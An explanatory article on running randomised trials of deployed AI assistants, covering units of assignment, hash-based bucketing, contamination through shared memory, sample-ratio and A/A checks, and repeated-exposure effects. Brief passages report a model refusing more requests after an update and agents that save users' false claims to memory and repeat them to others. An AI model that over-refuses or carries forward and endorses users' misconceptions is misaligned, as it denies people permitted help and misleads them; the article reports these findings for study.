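# Randomised trials of deployed AI assistants: assigning sessions or users, contamination, and uncertainty

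## Comparing two versions of an assistant by random assignment

In a randomised trial of a deployed AI assistant, a company or research team randomly assigns each user or each conversation to a version of the assistant, then compares the results. Technology companies usually call this an A/B test. The versions may differ in the underlying language model, the standing instructions that developers give it, or the interface. Microsoft runs such trials on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, and Khan Academy runs them on Khanmigo, a tutor for schoolchildren.

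Developers can also compare versions offline, on stored conversations, as Khan Academy does before trying them with live users. But its offline tests grade one reply at a time, and Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* that a different reply could change what the student does next. They rely mainly on live experiments to measure quality.

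### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The simplest live comparison, before and after a switch, needs no random assignment, but it mixes the model's effect with other changes. If a company moves everyone to the new model on 1 July and compares July with June, the users, their tasks and the season also differ between the two months.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured how much such a population can change. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The share of conversations with a completed task also rose. They then followed some 12,000 individual users and found that most people's habits barely changed. The population-wide changes were about three times as large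 as the changes within users, mainly because newcomers arrived with different habits. If Microsoft had launched a new model halfway through, a before-and-after comparison of completion rates would have wrongly attributed the newcomers' effect to the model.

The completion measure in that work is rough. A language model labelled the conversations and often disagreed with human annotators, and many of the "incomplete" conversations contained no task (the user just typed "Hi"). This is a problem for the study, but it also shows how a success metric can rise because users arrive with more concrete requests, even if the assistant hasn't improved.

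Existing users may change as well. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is a running total, so it could not have fallen. Use also varies by day and season. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified 37.5 million Copilot conversations and found more programming than gaming on weekdays and the reverse at weekends. Programming was much more common in January than in September, and some school subjects became less common over the summer. If a company launches a model on Friday evening and compares its weekend results with the old model's weekday results, it is partly comparing programming conversations with gaming ones.

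Random assignment accounts for changes that nobody recorded, as well as recorded ones, such as country or topic, that an analyst could adjust for. Both versions run at the same time and chance alone decides who gets which, so newcomers and school holidays affect both groups about equally. Some chance imbalance remains, but it tends to shrink as the number of random draws grows.

Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, report a trial at the company T-Tech of a system that carries out routine steps for support staff, with about 15,000 customers per group. Staff spent 227 seconds per customer when they worked unaided and 139 seconds with the automation. In another of the company's comparisons, against a different baseline, the automated mode took 150 seconds. Random assignment justifies comparing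 227 with 139, because those groups ran side by side, but it does not justify mixing numbers from different trials. Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, decline to multiply the gains from two successive rounds of trials into one overall gain because the rounds had different baselines, dates and users.

### The vocabulary, with a worked example

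Suppose a company wants to know whether a candidate model, B, does better than its assistant's current model, A. The assistant has 2,000 users, and each holds 10 sessions during the trial, for a total of 20,000. Half the sessions run on A and half on B. After each session, the company records only whether the problem was solved. Model A solves the problem in 60% of its sessions.

A *session* is one bounded conversation or task with the assistant, usually of several turns, such as one user's attempt to fix a broken spreadsheet formula. Products use the word differently. In the design tool that *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes, a "session" is a visit, a "conversation" is the dialogue inside a project, and every prompt creates a new "task". Khan Academy counts "threads". Anyone comparing two trials therefore has to check which unit each one used.

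A *condition* is one of the versions being compared, here model A or model B. It includes everything that differs between the groups, which may be more than the model. In one of the GitHub Copilot trials, the model stayed the same and the change was a client setting that stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing. This setting reduced the number of suggestions users dismissed by 22%.

The *unit of assignment* is what each random draw assigns to a version of the assistant. It is the user in the GitHub Copilot trials, and the conversation in the tests of software agents in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025). It can also be a whole customer organisation, as in the business software described in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), where everybody under one contract must have the same features. The *unit of analysis* is what one row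 of the outcome data stands for, and it can differ from the unit of assignment. Khan Academy analyses threads even when it assigns students. In the invented example, the company may make 2,000 draws, one per user, and have 20,000 rows.

An *estimand* is the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. For the invented assistant, it could be the success rate if all 20,000 sessions ran on B, minus the success rate if all of them ran on A. In real traffic, some people use an assistant far more than others, so researchers must also choose whether to average over sessions or over users. Someone with 100 sessions counts a hundred times in an average over sessions but only once in an average over users. The GitHub Copilot teams average most metrics per user, and for the amount of accepted code they also cap each user's total. In the invented example, everybody has ten sessions, so the two averages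 agree.

The trial estimates this quantity, and a different set of random draws would have produced a slightly different estimate. The *standard error* measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the company reran the trial many times. If the estimated difference typically strayed from its average by one percentage point, the standard error would be one point. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated so that 95% of the ranges from repeated trials would contain the true value. When Khan Academy shortened the output of a component that checks the mathematics behind Khanmigo's replies, the number of turns per conversation rose by 4.65%, plus or minus 2.98 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.7% to 7.6%.

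Finally, the *intention-to-treat effect* is the effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the person used it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites a 238-physician trial of software that drafts notes from medical consultations. The physicians used it in only about 30–34% of visits, and about 15% of those given it never used it. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every physician in the group they were randomly assigned to. This dilutes the measured effect but keeps the comparison fair, since physicians who choose to use a new tool may differ from those who don't.

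An analysis can easily lose that protection by accident. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) reports a trial of a quiz recommender in which 713 people registered, but the analysis included only the 211 who had answered at least 30 questions. This filter was applied after random assignment, so, as the paper acknowledges, the result is not an intention-to-treat estimate for everyone who registered. If one version bores people into quitting early, a filter like this drops those people from the analysis.

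### Potential outcomes and the no-interference assumption

Statisticians write the logic of a trial in terms of *potential outcomes*. For session *i*, let Y<sub>i</sub>(A) be the outcome if the session runs on model A and Y<sub>i</sub>(B) the outcome if it runs on model B, with 1 for "solved" and 0 for "not solved". A session with Y<sub>i</sub>(A) = 0 and Y<sub>i</sub>(B) = 1 is one that B would rescue. The effect of B on that session is

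Y<sub>i</sub>(B) − Y<sub>i</sub>(A),

and the average effect is the mean of this difference over all sessions.

We never observe both Y<sub>i</sub>(A) and Y<sub>i</sub>(B), because each session runs on only one model. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) gives this its usual name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Random assignment lets us estimate the average difference between the models, but not the difference for a single session. The sessions assigned to A are a random sample of all the sessions, so their success rate estimates the average of Y<sub>i</sub>(A), and the same goes for B. The simplest estimate of the average difference, as in *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023), is the observed success rate under B minus the rate under A.

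Writing Y<sub>i</sub>(A) means assuming that the outcome of session *i* depends only on the model that session *i* got. This is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that each condition come in a single version and that one unit's outcome not depend on another unit's assignment. The second requirement is the *no-interference assumption*. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, repeats a farming example from the statistician Donald Rubin, in which rain washes fertiliser from a treated plot onto an untreated one, which then no longer shows how crops grow without fertiliser.

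Assigning users to versions requires assuming that one person's results don't depend on which version anyone else got. Assigning sessions also requires assuming that a session's results don't depend on which version the same person got in earlier sessions, which is much harder to believe.

### Why an assistant strains the assumption

For many web pages the assumption is harmless. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) gives the example of a search engine that tests a new colour scheme and measures how long people stay. The colours one visitor sees hardly affect other visitors, and they probably have little effect on the same visitor a month later.

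An assistant is different partly because a conversation has several turns. In Hicke and Tomlinson's daily samples, conversations averaged between four and five messages, counting both sides. The user's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. This isn't a problem if one model handles the whole session, because the entire exchange then counts towards that model's outcome. But it rules out randomising each turn separately, because model B could then take over a conversation that model A had already influenced.

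People also use an assistant repeatedly. The 11,905 users whom Hicke and Tomlinson followed held 812,650 conversations, about 68 each, though the sample deliberately over-represents frequent users. Someone who got good help from B on Monday may bring a harder problem on Tuesday and be randomly assigned to A. This is one form of contamination, in which exposure to one condition changes outcomes recorded under the other.

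The product may also store information from earlier sessions. Since April 2025, ChatGPT's memory has drawn on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a memory that is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Claude saves to it during the chat, according to an Anthropic help page, so the next conversation can already use what was saved. If both models in a trial read from the same memory, notes saved under B can shape a session under A even when the user has forgotten the earlier conversation.

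The single-version part of the assumption can also fail when a model is updated during a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how AI affects human performance. One described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, and warned that a trial spanning such an update would be "comparing apples and oranges". If an update reaches both groups at once, the comparison can stay fair, but it then measures the effect of a system that changed during the trial. This happened in the trial of the design tool in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, when the product's default mode moved to a newer model partway through.

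Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, deal with returning users by letting the outcome depend on everything the person has had so far. They write about professionals who see or do not see an algorithm's recommendation, but the idea carries over to models A and B. A user's tenth session then has one potential outcome for each possible sequence of ten models. That makes 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, where the simple notation had two. Several different estimands now come into view:

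- The *global effect* at the tenth session is Y(B, …, B, B) − Y(A, …, A, A): everyone has B all the time, against nobody ever having it.
- The *immediate effect* is Y(A, …, A, B) − Y(A, …, A, A): the user meets B for the first time, after nine sessions with A.
- The *habituation effect* is Y(B, …, B, B) − Y(A, …, A, B): the user has B now in both cases, but in one of them is already used to it.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. A model could therefore do well when people first use it and badly in the long run, or the other way round. A company that is about to replace A for everyone generally wants to know the global effect. Researchers seldom take the distinction into account. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in Wang and Baiocchi's review, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

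### Whole users or single sessions

The company with 2,000 users can randomise in two ways. It can assign users, so that 1,000 people have model A for all ten sessions and the other 1,000 have model B. Or it can assign each session separately, with an equal chance of either model, so that a typical user gets about five sessions with each.

| | Assign whole users | Assign single sessions |
|---|---|---|
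| Random draws | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Sessions under each model | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Users who meet both models | none | about 1,996 |
| Users whose ten sessions all ran on B | 1,000 | about 2 |

The last row matters for the global effect. When sessions are assigned by coin toss, only about two people in the whole trial have used only B by the end of their tenth session, and about two have used only A. This isn't a problem if earlier sessions don't affect later ones, because a session on B is then the same whatever came before it. Otherwise, the trial has almost no direct observations of the situation the company plans to create.

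Khan Academy uses both methods. Udeshi and colleagues assign most of their experiments by thread to get as many independent data points as possible, even though one student may then see both versions. They assign large interface changes by student, so each student sees only one version. Assigning sessions usually gives a more precise estimate from the same traffic, because each user serves as their own comparison, but assigning users gives an estimate closer to what would happen if everyone had the new model all the time.

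## How live traffic is divided between conditions

Whichever unit a company assigns, its servers must determine that unit's condition every time a message arrives, and must get the same result each time. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) reports that the shopping company Wish did this hundreds of thousands of times a second. Companies typically calculate the condition from an identifier so that they don't have to look it up in a stored list.

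### From an identifier to a condition

The calculation uses a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any text into a number that looks random. The same text always produces the same number, while slightly different texts should produce unrelated ones. For the invented company with models A and B, assigning user 42 takes four steps:

1. The server joins the user's identifier to a label that belongs to this experiment alone, known as a *salt*. The result might be "model-trial.42".
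2. The hash function turns this text into a very large number.
3. The server divides that number by 1,000 and keeps the remainder, say 637. This is the user's *bucket*.
4. Buckets 0 to 499 get model A and buckets 500 to 999 get model B, so user 42 gets B.

*Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes a system of this kind at Facebook. Because the calculation is deterministic, separate services can each run it and get the same result, even if they are written in different programming languages.

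A trial can leave some buckets unused. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, from Google Labs, hashed signed-in users into 1,000 buckets. It gave each condition 1% of users for four days, then increased that to 100 buckets each. Starting small limits the harm from a bad version, and adding buckets later brings in more users without moving anyone already assigned to a condition.

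Wish originally hashed each user twice, with a different suffix each time, once to decide whether the user entered the trial and once to decide the condition. The two results were related, so among the users who entered, some buckets were fuller than others. Li and colleagues switched to a single number from 0 to 9,999 for each user, using the first two digits for entry and the last two for the condition. This evened out the buckets, but with the old hash function a user's condition in one experiment still helped predict their condition in another. Two other hash functions passed tests for both problems.

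### Separate salts for separate experiments

Suppose the company is also testing a new screen layout. If it reuses the bucket numbers, everyone with model B also gets the new layout, and nobody can tell which change caused any difference in the results. A new salt reshuffles the users, so about half of each model's users get the new layout, and it affects both sides of the comparison about equally.

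Sitecore, which makes website software, lets its customers either give a visitor the same bucket number in every experiment or draw a separate number for each one. Using the same number is useful when several pages have to change together. Developers of AI assistants usually need separate draws because they run many experiments at once. Pedro Tabacof, a scientist at the customer-service company Fin, told the podcast *The Experimentation Edge* that Fin has one to two dozen experiments running at any time.

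Separate salts don't help if two changes can't sensibly run together, such as two rewrites of the same instructions. For these cases, Udeshi and colleagues explain, Khan Academy divides its traffic so that no conversation enters both trials. Facebook similarly hashed users into segments and gave each experiment its own segments, then hashed the users again with a new salt to assign them to conditions within the experiment. Without the second hash, all the users in a segment that had just spent a month on a bad version could land in the same condition of the next trial.

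### Changing the identifier changes the unit

To change the unit of assignment, a developer only has to change the text that goes into the hash.

| Hashed together with the salt | What stays on one condition |
|---|---|
| User ID | All of one person's sessions |
| User ID and session ID | One session; the person's next session may get the other condition |
| Workspace ID | Everybody in a team or company |
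| User ID and message number | A single reply, so the model can change in mid-conversation |

Bakshy and colleagues use a Facebook test that hid the comments under 5% of posts to show that the effect a trial estimates depends on what is hashed to assign conditions. Hashing the viewer and the post together hides the comments on a different 5% of posts from each person. Hashing only the viewer hides all comments from 5% of people, who may then use the whole site differently. Hashing only the post hides the comments on 5% of posts from everybody, so fewer people comment on those posts and others have less to respond to.

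An off-the-shelf tool may determine by default whether a trial randomises sessions or users. Google Cloud's *Traffic splitting (A/B testing)* describes a tool that randomises sessions with customer-service agents. Google Cloud's *CCAI Platform conversational agent A/B testing* explains how to send a percentage of incoming calls or chats to each of two agents in the company's call-centre product. The setup doesn't use a user identifier, so someone who calls twice may reach both agents.

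### Where a session ends

A company that randomly assigns each session to a condition has to define when a session ends. This could be when the user opens a new chat, after half an hour of inactivity, or when a support ticket closes. A timeout is risky for an assistant because the model may change mid-conversation if someone returns to a chat after lunch and the system randomly assigns the condition again.

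The software-agent trial in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* kept each conversation on its original version, even if the user came back later. The safest way to do this is to store the condition with the conversation. If the server instead recalculates the condition after the company has reallocated the buckets, an old chat can switch models. *Thread-Level Randomization for Chatbot Experiments*, a guide from FeatBit, which sells software for controlled releases, also recommends keeping every turn on one version until a planned boundary.

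A sensible place to divide sessions is where the assistant starts again without the earlier transcript, though users partly decide when that happens. Some keep one chat open for weeks and use it for everything. Others start a new chat after a bad answer, so one problem can produce three failed sessions and a successful one. If users restart more often with model B than with model A, B's success rate per session will be lower even if people eventually solve as many problems with it. Counting restarts separately helps to detect this.

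### Memory written under the other condition

If an assistant remembers earlier chats, they can affect its replies in a new one. Khan Academy tested giving its tutor the text of all the student's conversations about the same skill from the previous 24 hours, and students' cognitive engagement rose by about 5%. In a trial that randomly assigned each conversation to one of two versions of the tutor, this feature would include one version's replies in the text given to the other.

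The company can switch memory off for the trial. This stops notes from crossing between conditions, but it tests a product that nobody will use afterwards and hides any advantage B has in choosing what to remember. The company can instead keep a separate memory for each condition, but users then have to tell the assistant things twice, and each model has only about half its usual notes. A third option is to leave the shared memory alone and record which condition wrote each note. This keeps the product realistic but allows contamination. Analysts can use the records to see how often contamination happened, but they can't simply drop the affected sessions, because people with many notes differ from people with few.

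Assigning users rather than sessions avoids most contamination through the assistant's memory. All new notes in a person's memory come from one model, and randomisation spreads notes from before the trial evenly across the two groups, so memory can stay on. Everyone in a workspace with shared memory still needs to be in the same condition.

### Signed-out users and several devices

Hashing a user ID works only if the company knows who the user is. For signed-out visitors, it may have only an identifier stored in the browser, and a person gets a new one when they use a second device or clear their browser data. If traffic is split equally between two conditions, a person with two unlinked devices has a 50% chance of being assigned to both.

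*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial of sales assistants on 100 websites. The system hashed a visitor identifier with a different salt for each site and linked devices when customers logged in. Linking helps the analysis but can't change what customers saw before logging in. The Google Labs trial avoided this problem by including only signed-in users, so it provides no evidence about anyone else.

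Some traffic has no lasting user identity. The advertising trial in *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) randomised by user where possible and by request for people who had opted out of tracking. Randomising by request would change an assistant's model within a conversation, but a company can randomise by conversation instead. It should then report signed-out traffic separately, because that traffic is in effect a second trial with a different unit of randomisation.

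### When another model answers

A reply may come from a model other than the one assigned. In mid-2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT Plus users send up to 160 messages every three hours with GPT-5.5, then moved them to a smaller model. Its limits for free users could also vary with system conditions. OpenAI says that under the newer GPT-6 arrangements, ChatGPT may also continue with another model after a user reaches a limit on extended reasoning.

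If model B is more engaging than A and its users send more messages, they reach the limit sooner and the smaller model handles more of their conversations. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts those conversations under B, so it doesn't exclude B's most engaged users.

Load can also affect the two conditions unequally. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI ran short of capacity for one group of GPT-5.2 servers, and paying users got more errors than usual for about 105 minutes. If models A and B run on separate servers, a shortage like this affects only one condition. A model that runs fast enough on 10% of the traffic may also slow down when it has to serve everyone.

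Response speed alone can change the results. When Fin deliberately slowed its assistant's replies, positive feedback rose. Tabacof guesses that a short wait makes the assistant seem to be working harder. In many later tests of faster versions, Fin added a third group that got the new version at the old speed.

Companies also update models without renaming them. On the day of that capacity shortage, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and in the service that other companies build on. Tannenbaum guarded against such changes by using a fixed version of the competing model throughout the five-month trial. If an update is unavoidable, analysts can compare the groups separately before and after it, as the Google Labs team did. In that team's control group, server errors fell from 1.3% to 0.33% of tasks between the two periods, a far bigger change than any difference observed between conditions.

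Companies can avoid changing their own instructions to the assistant mid-trial. *How to A/B Test AI Features*, by GrowthBook, whose testing software Khan Academy uses, calls such changes the most common mistake. After a change, one group mixes people who used the assistant under both sets of instructions with people who used it only under the later set. Starting a new experiment and randomly assigning people again is cleaner. *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal-health assistant, excluded the whole early rollout from its main analysis after the assignment code was changed during that period.

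### What to log for each reply

Google Cloud's session-splitting tool records the version that handled each turn. That is a good start, but the problems above call for more:

- the user, workspace and session identifiers, and the position of the reply in the session;
- the experiment, its salt, the assigned condition and the time of assignment;
- the exact model and instructions that produced the reply, and the reason for any fallback;
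- the stored notes or earlier conversations that the model received, with the condition that wrote them;
- the response time, and any error or retry.

A trial's log needs separate fields for the assigned condition and the model that replied. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests to Anthropic's Claude went to the wrong servers in August and September 2025, and that the company took too long to notice. A log that recorded only the intended destinations would not show such a fault.

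Bakshy and colleagues also recommend logging when a user first reaches the feature under test. Users who never reach it can't be affected, and excluding them makes the estimate more precise, but this is safe only if the condition doesn't affect who reaches the feature. *MATRI* more cautiously followed everyone for 14 days from assignment and kept users who never wrote anything substantive in the analysis, counting their engagement as zero.

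### The sample-ratio check

If a trial is meant to split its traffic equally, the groups should come out nearly equal. A *sample-ratio mismatch* is a gap too large to put down to chance. Suppose the invented company assigns single sessions and finds 10,300 under A and 9,700 under B, where it expected 10,000 each. The usual chi-square test squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds the results:

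χ² = (10,300 − 10,000)² / 10,000 + (9,700 − 10,000)² / 10,000 = 9 + 9 = 18.

With fair draws, a χ² of 18 or more would occur about twice in 100,000 trials. A split of 10,100 to 9,900 gives χ² = 2, and about one fair trial in six produces a value at least that large. Tannenbaum investigated any site where the probability was below 0.001. With 20,000 sessions, that would allow splits up to about 10,230 to 9,770. A strict threshold makes sense for companies that run hundreds of trials, since a 5% threshold would flag one fair trial in twenty.

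A 3% shortfall can bias the comparison because the missing sessions are rarely typical. Suppose 10,300 sessions started on each model and both models solved 60% of them, or 6,180. Model B crashed in 600 of its unsolved sessions, and each crash deleted the session's record. The log then contains 6,180 successes in 9,700 sessions, or 63.7%. B appears almost four points better than A only because its crashed sessions are missing. Reweighting the groups to equal size would not correct this error. The company has to find the cause before it trusts any result from the trial.

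A mismatch in group sizes sometimes has a harmless cause. Two of Tannenbaum's 100 sites failed the check because their cookie-consent banners had recorded some events twice, and the analysis excluded the affected sessions. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells one of the assistants, and no outside statistician reviewed the trial. *MATRI* had 14,961 users in one group and 15,038 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. None of the trials in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* showed a mismatch.

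The check has to count whatever the company assigned. If it had assigned users, 10,300 sessions against 9,700 might only mean that people came back more often under A, which would be an effect of the models. Khan Academy therefore uses the number of conversations to check its randomisation only when it assigns conversations. In the Google Labs trial, the new version had 1.3% fewer daily active users. This could be because more people stopped using the new version or because fewer were assigned to it, and the team says it would need each user's assignment and retention records to find out.

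### The A/A test

In an *A/A test* a company runs the whole procedure but gives both groups the same version. Any difference between them must come from chance or from a fault in assignment, logging or analysis. Wish found both its uneven shares and its correlated experiments this way. Tannenbaum ran one on all 100 sites in the two months before the sales assistants went live, and 98 passed. With a 5% threshold, about five would fail by chance, so two failures do not suggest a fault.

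Repeated A/A tests can also show whether a company's standard errors are the right size. But they can't reveal a fault that only the new version causes, such as the crashes in the example, so the sample-ratio check is still necessary during the real trial.

### Users by default, or conversations for bounded tasks

Practitioners disagree about which unit to start from. GrowthBook's guide recommends assigning users whenever people come back to the product. It argues that users may notice an assistant changing between visits, and that a company can't cleanly measure retention if each user has used both versions. It recommends the same for features that seem one-off, such as article summaries, because the same reader will see another summary tomorrow. Where colleagues talk to each other about the product, it suggests assigning whole accounts, although this leaves far fewer units.

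FeatBit's *Should AI Experiments Randomize by User or Conversation?* favours randomising by user for lasting changes, such as a writing assistant's usual style. It favours randomising by conversation when the change affects one task and the outcome belongs to that task, with support chats and tutoring sessions as typical cases. But FeatBit's *Conversation-Level Randomization for AI Experiments* warns against randomising by conversation if conversations are hard to identify, few or reused for unrelated jobs.

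Khan Academy is the best-known example of assigning conversations. GrowthBook's general guide describes this choice as a deliberate exception made for statistical power, while GrowthBook's *What I Learned from Khan Academy About A/B Testing AI* says it is critical because tutoring quality is a property of a conversation. The second argument is weak, because a company can assign users and still score every conversation. The customer-service trial in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) did this, assigning users and using sessions as a unit of analysis.

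Precision is the better argument for assigning conversations. This argument is strongest when tasks are short and separate, the assistant keeps no memory between them, and the company wants to know how well each version handles a single task. For a general assistant with memory that people use every day, GrowthBook's default is safer. These guides, all from companies that sell testing software, rely on experience and plausible examples. None reports running the same comparison with both methods of assignment to see how much the results differ.

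## Contamination: how one session changes another

If a company assigns sessions rather than users, its estimate applies to a full launch only if sessions don't affect each other. They can do so in at least six ways. Three work mainly through a single user: the assistant's stored memory, what the user has learned to expect, and files left over from earlier sessions. The other three connect different users. Colleagues share outputs, both versions may depend on the same servers or staff, and feedback on one version may train the other.

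### What one user carries into the next session

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, measured how stored memory affects later answers. In each of their 1,600 tasks, a scripted user made a questionable claim in one chat, and the agent then answered three neutral questions in a fresh chat. Only the notes the agent chose to write carried over between the two. In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right and asked for a method of keeping everything. The agent saved this as a preference. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to catalogue every item by that method. Across sixteen models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% of runs where it hadn't.

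That gap may overstate the effect of the notes, because a model that readily accepts a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it even without a note. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on one model, in which a firm instruction not to save claims lowered the failure rate to that of runs without a note.

Contamination through memory can also be stronger in one direction. In one framework, GPT-5.5 saved the claim in 58.9% of runs and GPT-6-Sol in 20.0%. If a company assigned sessions to these two models and let them share a memory, about three times as many such claims would pass from GPT-5.5's sessions to GPT-6-Sol's as the other way round.

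Notes can also omit the useful part of a conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems with conversations in which users expressed scientific, medical or moral misconceptions. Models agreed with the misconceptions up to 40% more often when they relied on a memory system than when they read the conversation itself. The main cause seems to be that the systems stored snippets of what the user had said and dropped the context that corrected it. So even if model A corrects a mistake on Monday, model B could start on Tuesday from a note that contains only the mistake.

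Logging which model wrote each note helps only if the notes stay separate. According to *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* in Tom's Guide, OpenAI's newer memory system combines information from past conversations and updates it automatically. If one summary draws on chats with both A and B, a label can't separate their contributions. Deleting the old chats doesn't help either, since OpenAI says ChatGPT keeps the memories it took from them.

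Users also remember earlier sessions. A student who learns fractions with one version of a tutor brings that knowledge to the next conversation, whichever version handles it. This is a risk in any tutoring trial that assigns conversations rather than students. Someone who has seen version B repair a whole spreadsheet may give version A an equally large job and be disappointed.

People may also judge the versions against each other. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a new ranking algorithm that gave up some likely bookings for a second goal. The new algorithm did clearly worse when Airbnb mixed both algorithms' results in a single list, but bookings hardly changed when each user saw only one algorithm's results. The old algorithm's listings looked better only because they appeared next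 to the new one's. Someone who alternates between A and B may make a similar comparison, which nobody could make after a full launch.

The third channel is the work that one session leaves for the next. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, tracks how often the assistant's edits stay in the user's code. Every edit that stays becomes part of the code the next session starts from. If B writes tangled code on Monday and A fails to extend it on Tuesday, the failure counts against A. The software-agent trial in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* ran each comparison for two to three weeks and let the same user meet several variants, so one variant could easily have worked on code that another had written.

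### What passes between users

Suppose model B writes an excellent report template for an analyst, who sends it to a colleague assigned to model A. The colleague's sessions improve, and the measured difference between the models shrinks. Wang and Baiocchi note that doctors can likewise raise or lower each other's opinion of a tool. They suggest assigning whole clusters or sites when this is likely. A two-layer hospital trial, described later, was designed to measure such spillover.

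One user's feedback can change another user's session when a model is retrained on it. Cursor retrains its model on live user reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. If everyone's reactions train both A and B, each version learns partly from the other's users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in systems that recommend content. Suppose algorithm A shows its users many new videos, producing data on which ones people like. Algorithm B can use that data to recommend the popular videos without showing its own users the unpopular ones, so it does better in the trial than it would alone.

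In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, with 100 users and 1,000 items, this effect was large for some pairs of algorithms. In the worst cases, an ordinary user-assigned trial overstated how often people took up an algorithm's recommendations by a factor of almost ten. The researchers also examined a real trial that assigned whole countries, in which the new algorithm promoted recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, engagement with new content was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries. This suggests that data from the treated countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere, but it is only a correlation across countries, and the researchers say it falls short of rigorous proof.

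A developer can avoid this channel by freezing both versions during the trial. If the versions must keep learning, the developer can train each only on its own users' feedback, but then each learns from less data than it would after a full launch. In a trial that gives B 10% of the traffic, B gets a ninth as much feedback as A. Making the two groups equal and leaving the remaining users out of the analysis removes this imbalance but not the shortage of data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls full isolation often infeasible. Cursor has a separate reason to attempt isolation, because it wants each model to learn from its own responses.

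Finally, the two versions may compete for capacity. If B writes answers twice as long and shares servers with A, A's users wait longer than they would without B. Sharing human staff can have the opposite effect. If B solves more customer problems without human help, A's customers also wait less time for a human agent, and part of B's benefit shows up in A's results.

Separate servers solve the first problem but not the second. For shared staff, a company can use a *switchback* design, which alternates the whole service between A and B, for example every day. Everyone is on the same version at any one time, but one day can affect the next, and all the traffic goes to the untested version while it is running.

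| Channel | Does assigning whole users block it? | What else a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Yes, unless several people share the memory | Assign whole workspaces |
| Learning and expectations | Yes, except for habits from before the trial | Run the trial for longer |
| Files and code | Yes for private work, no for shared projects | Assign whole teams |
| Colleagues who share outputs | No | Assign whole workspaces |
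| Shared servers or staff | No | Separate the servers, or alternate the whole service |
| Feedback that trains both versions | No | Freeze both versions, or train them separately |

When a trial assigns users rather than sessions, people still learn and assistants still write notes, but everything a user picks up from B during the trial counts towards B, as it would after a launch.

### Four effects of repeated use

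Wang and Baiocchi define a fourth effect, skilling, alongside the global, immediate and habituation effects introduced earlier. In their setting, B means having an algorithm's advice and A means not having it. Each effect below is an average over all users at their session number *t*. The last letter in each bracket is the model in session *t*, and the letters before it are the user's history.

| Effect | Formula |
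|---|---|
| Global, τ<sub>t</sub> | Y<sub>t</sub>(B, …, B, B) − Y<sub>t</sub>(A, …, A, A) |
| Immediate, δ<sub>t</sub> | Y<sub>t</sub>(A, …, A, B) − Y<sub>t</sub>(A, …, A, A) |
| Habituation, Δ<sub>t</sub> | Y<sub>t</sub>(B, …, B, B) − Y<sub>t</sub>(A, …, A, B) |
| Skilling, λ<sub>t</sub> | Y<sub>t</sub>(B, …, B, A) − Y<sub>t</sub>(A, …, A, A) |

If you add the immediate and habituation effects, the term Y<sub>t</sub>(A, …, A, B) cancels, which leaves the global effect:

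τ<sub>t</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + Δ<sub>t</sub>.

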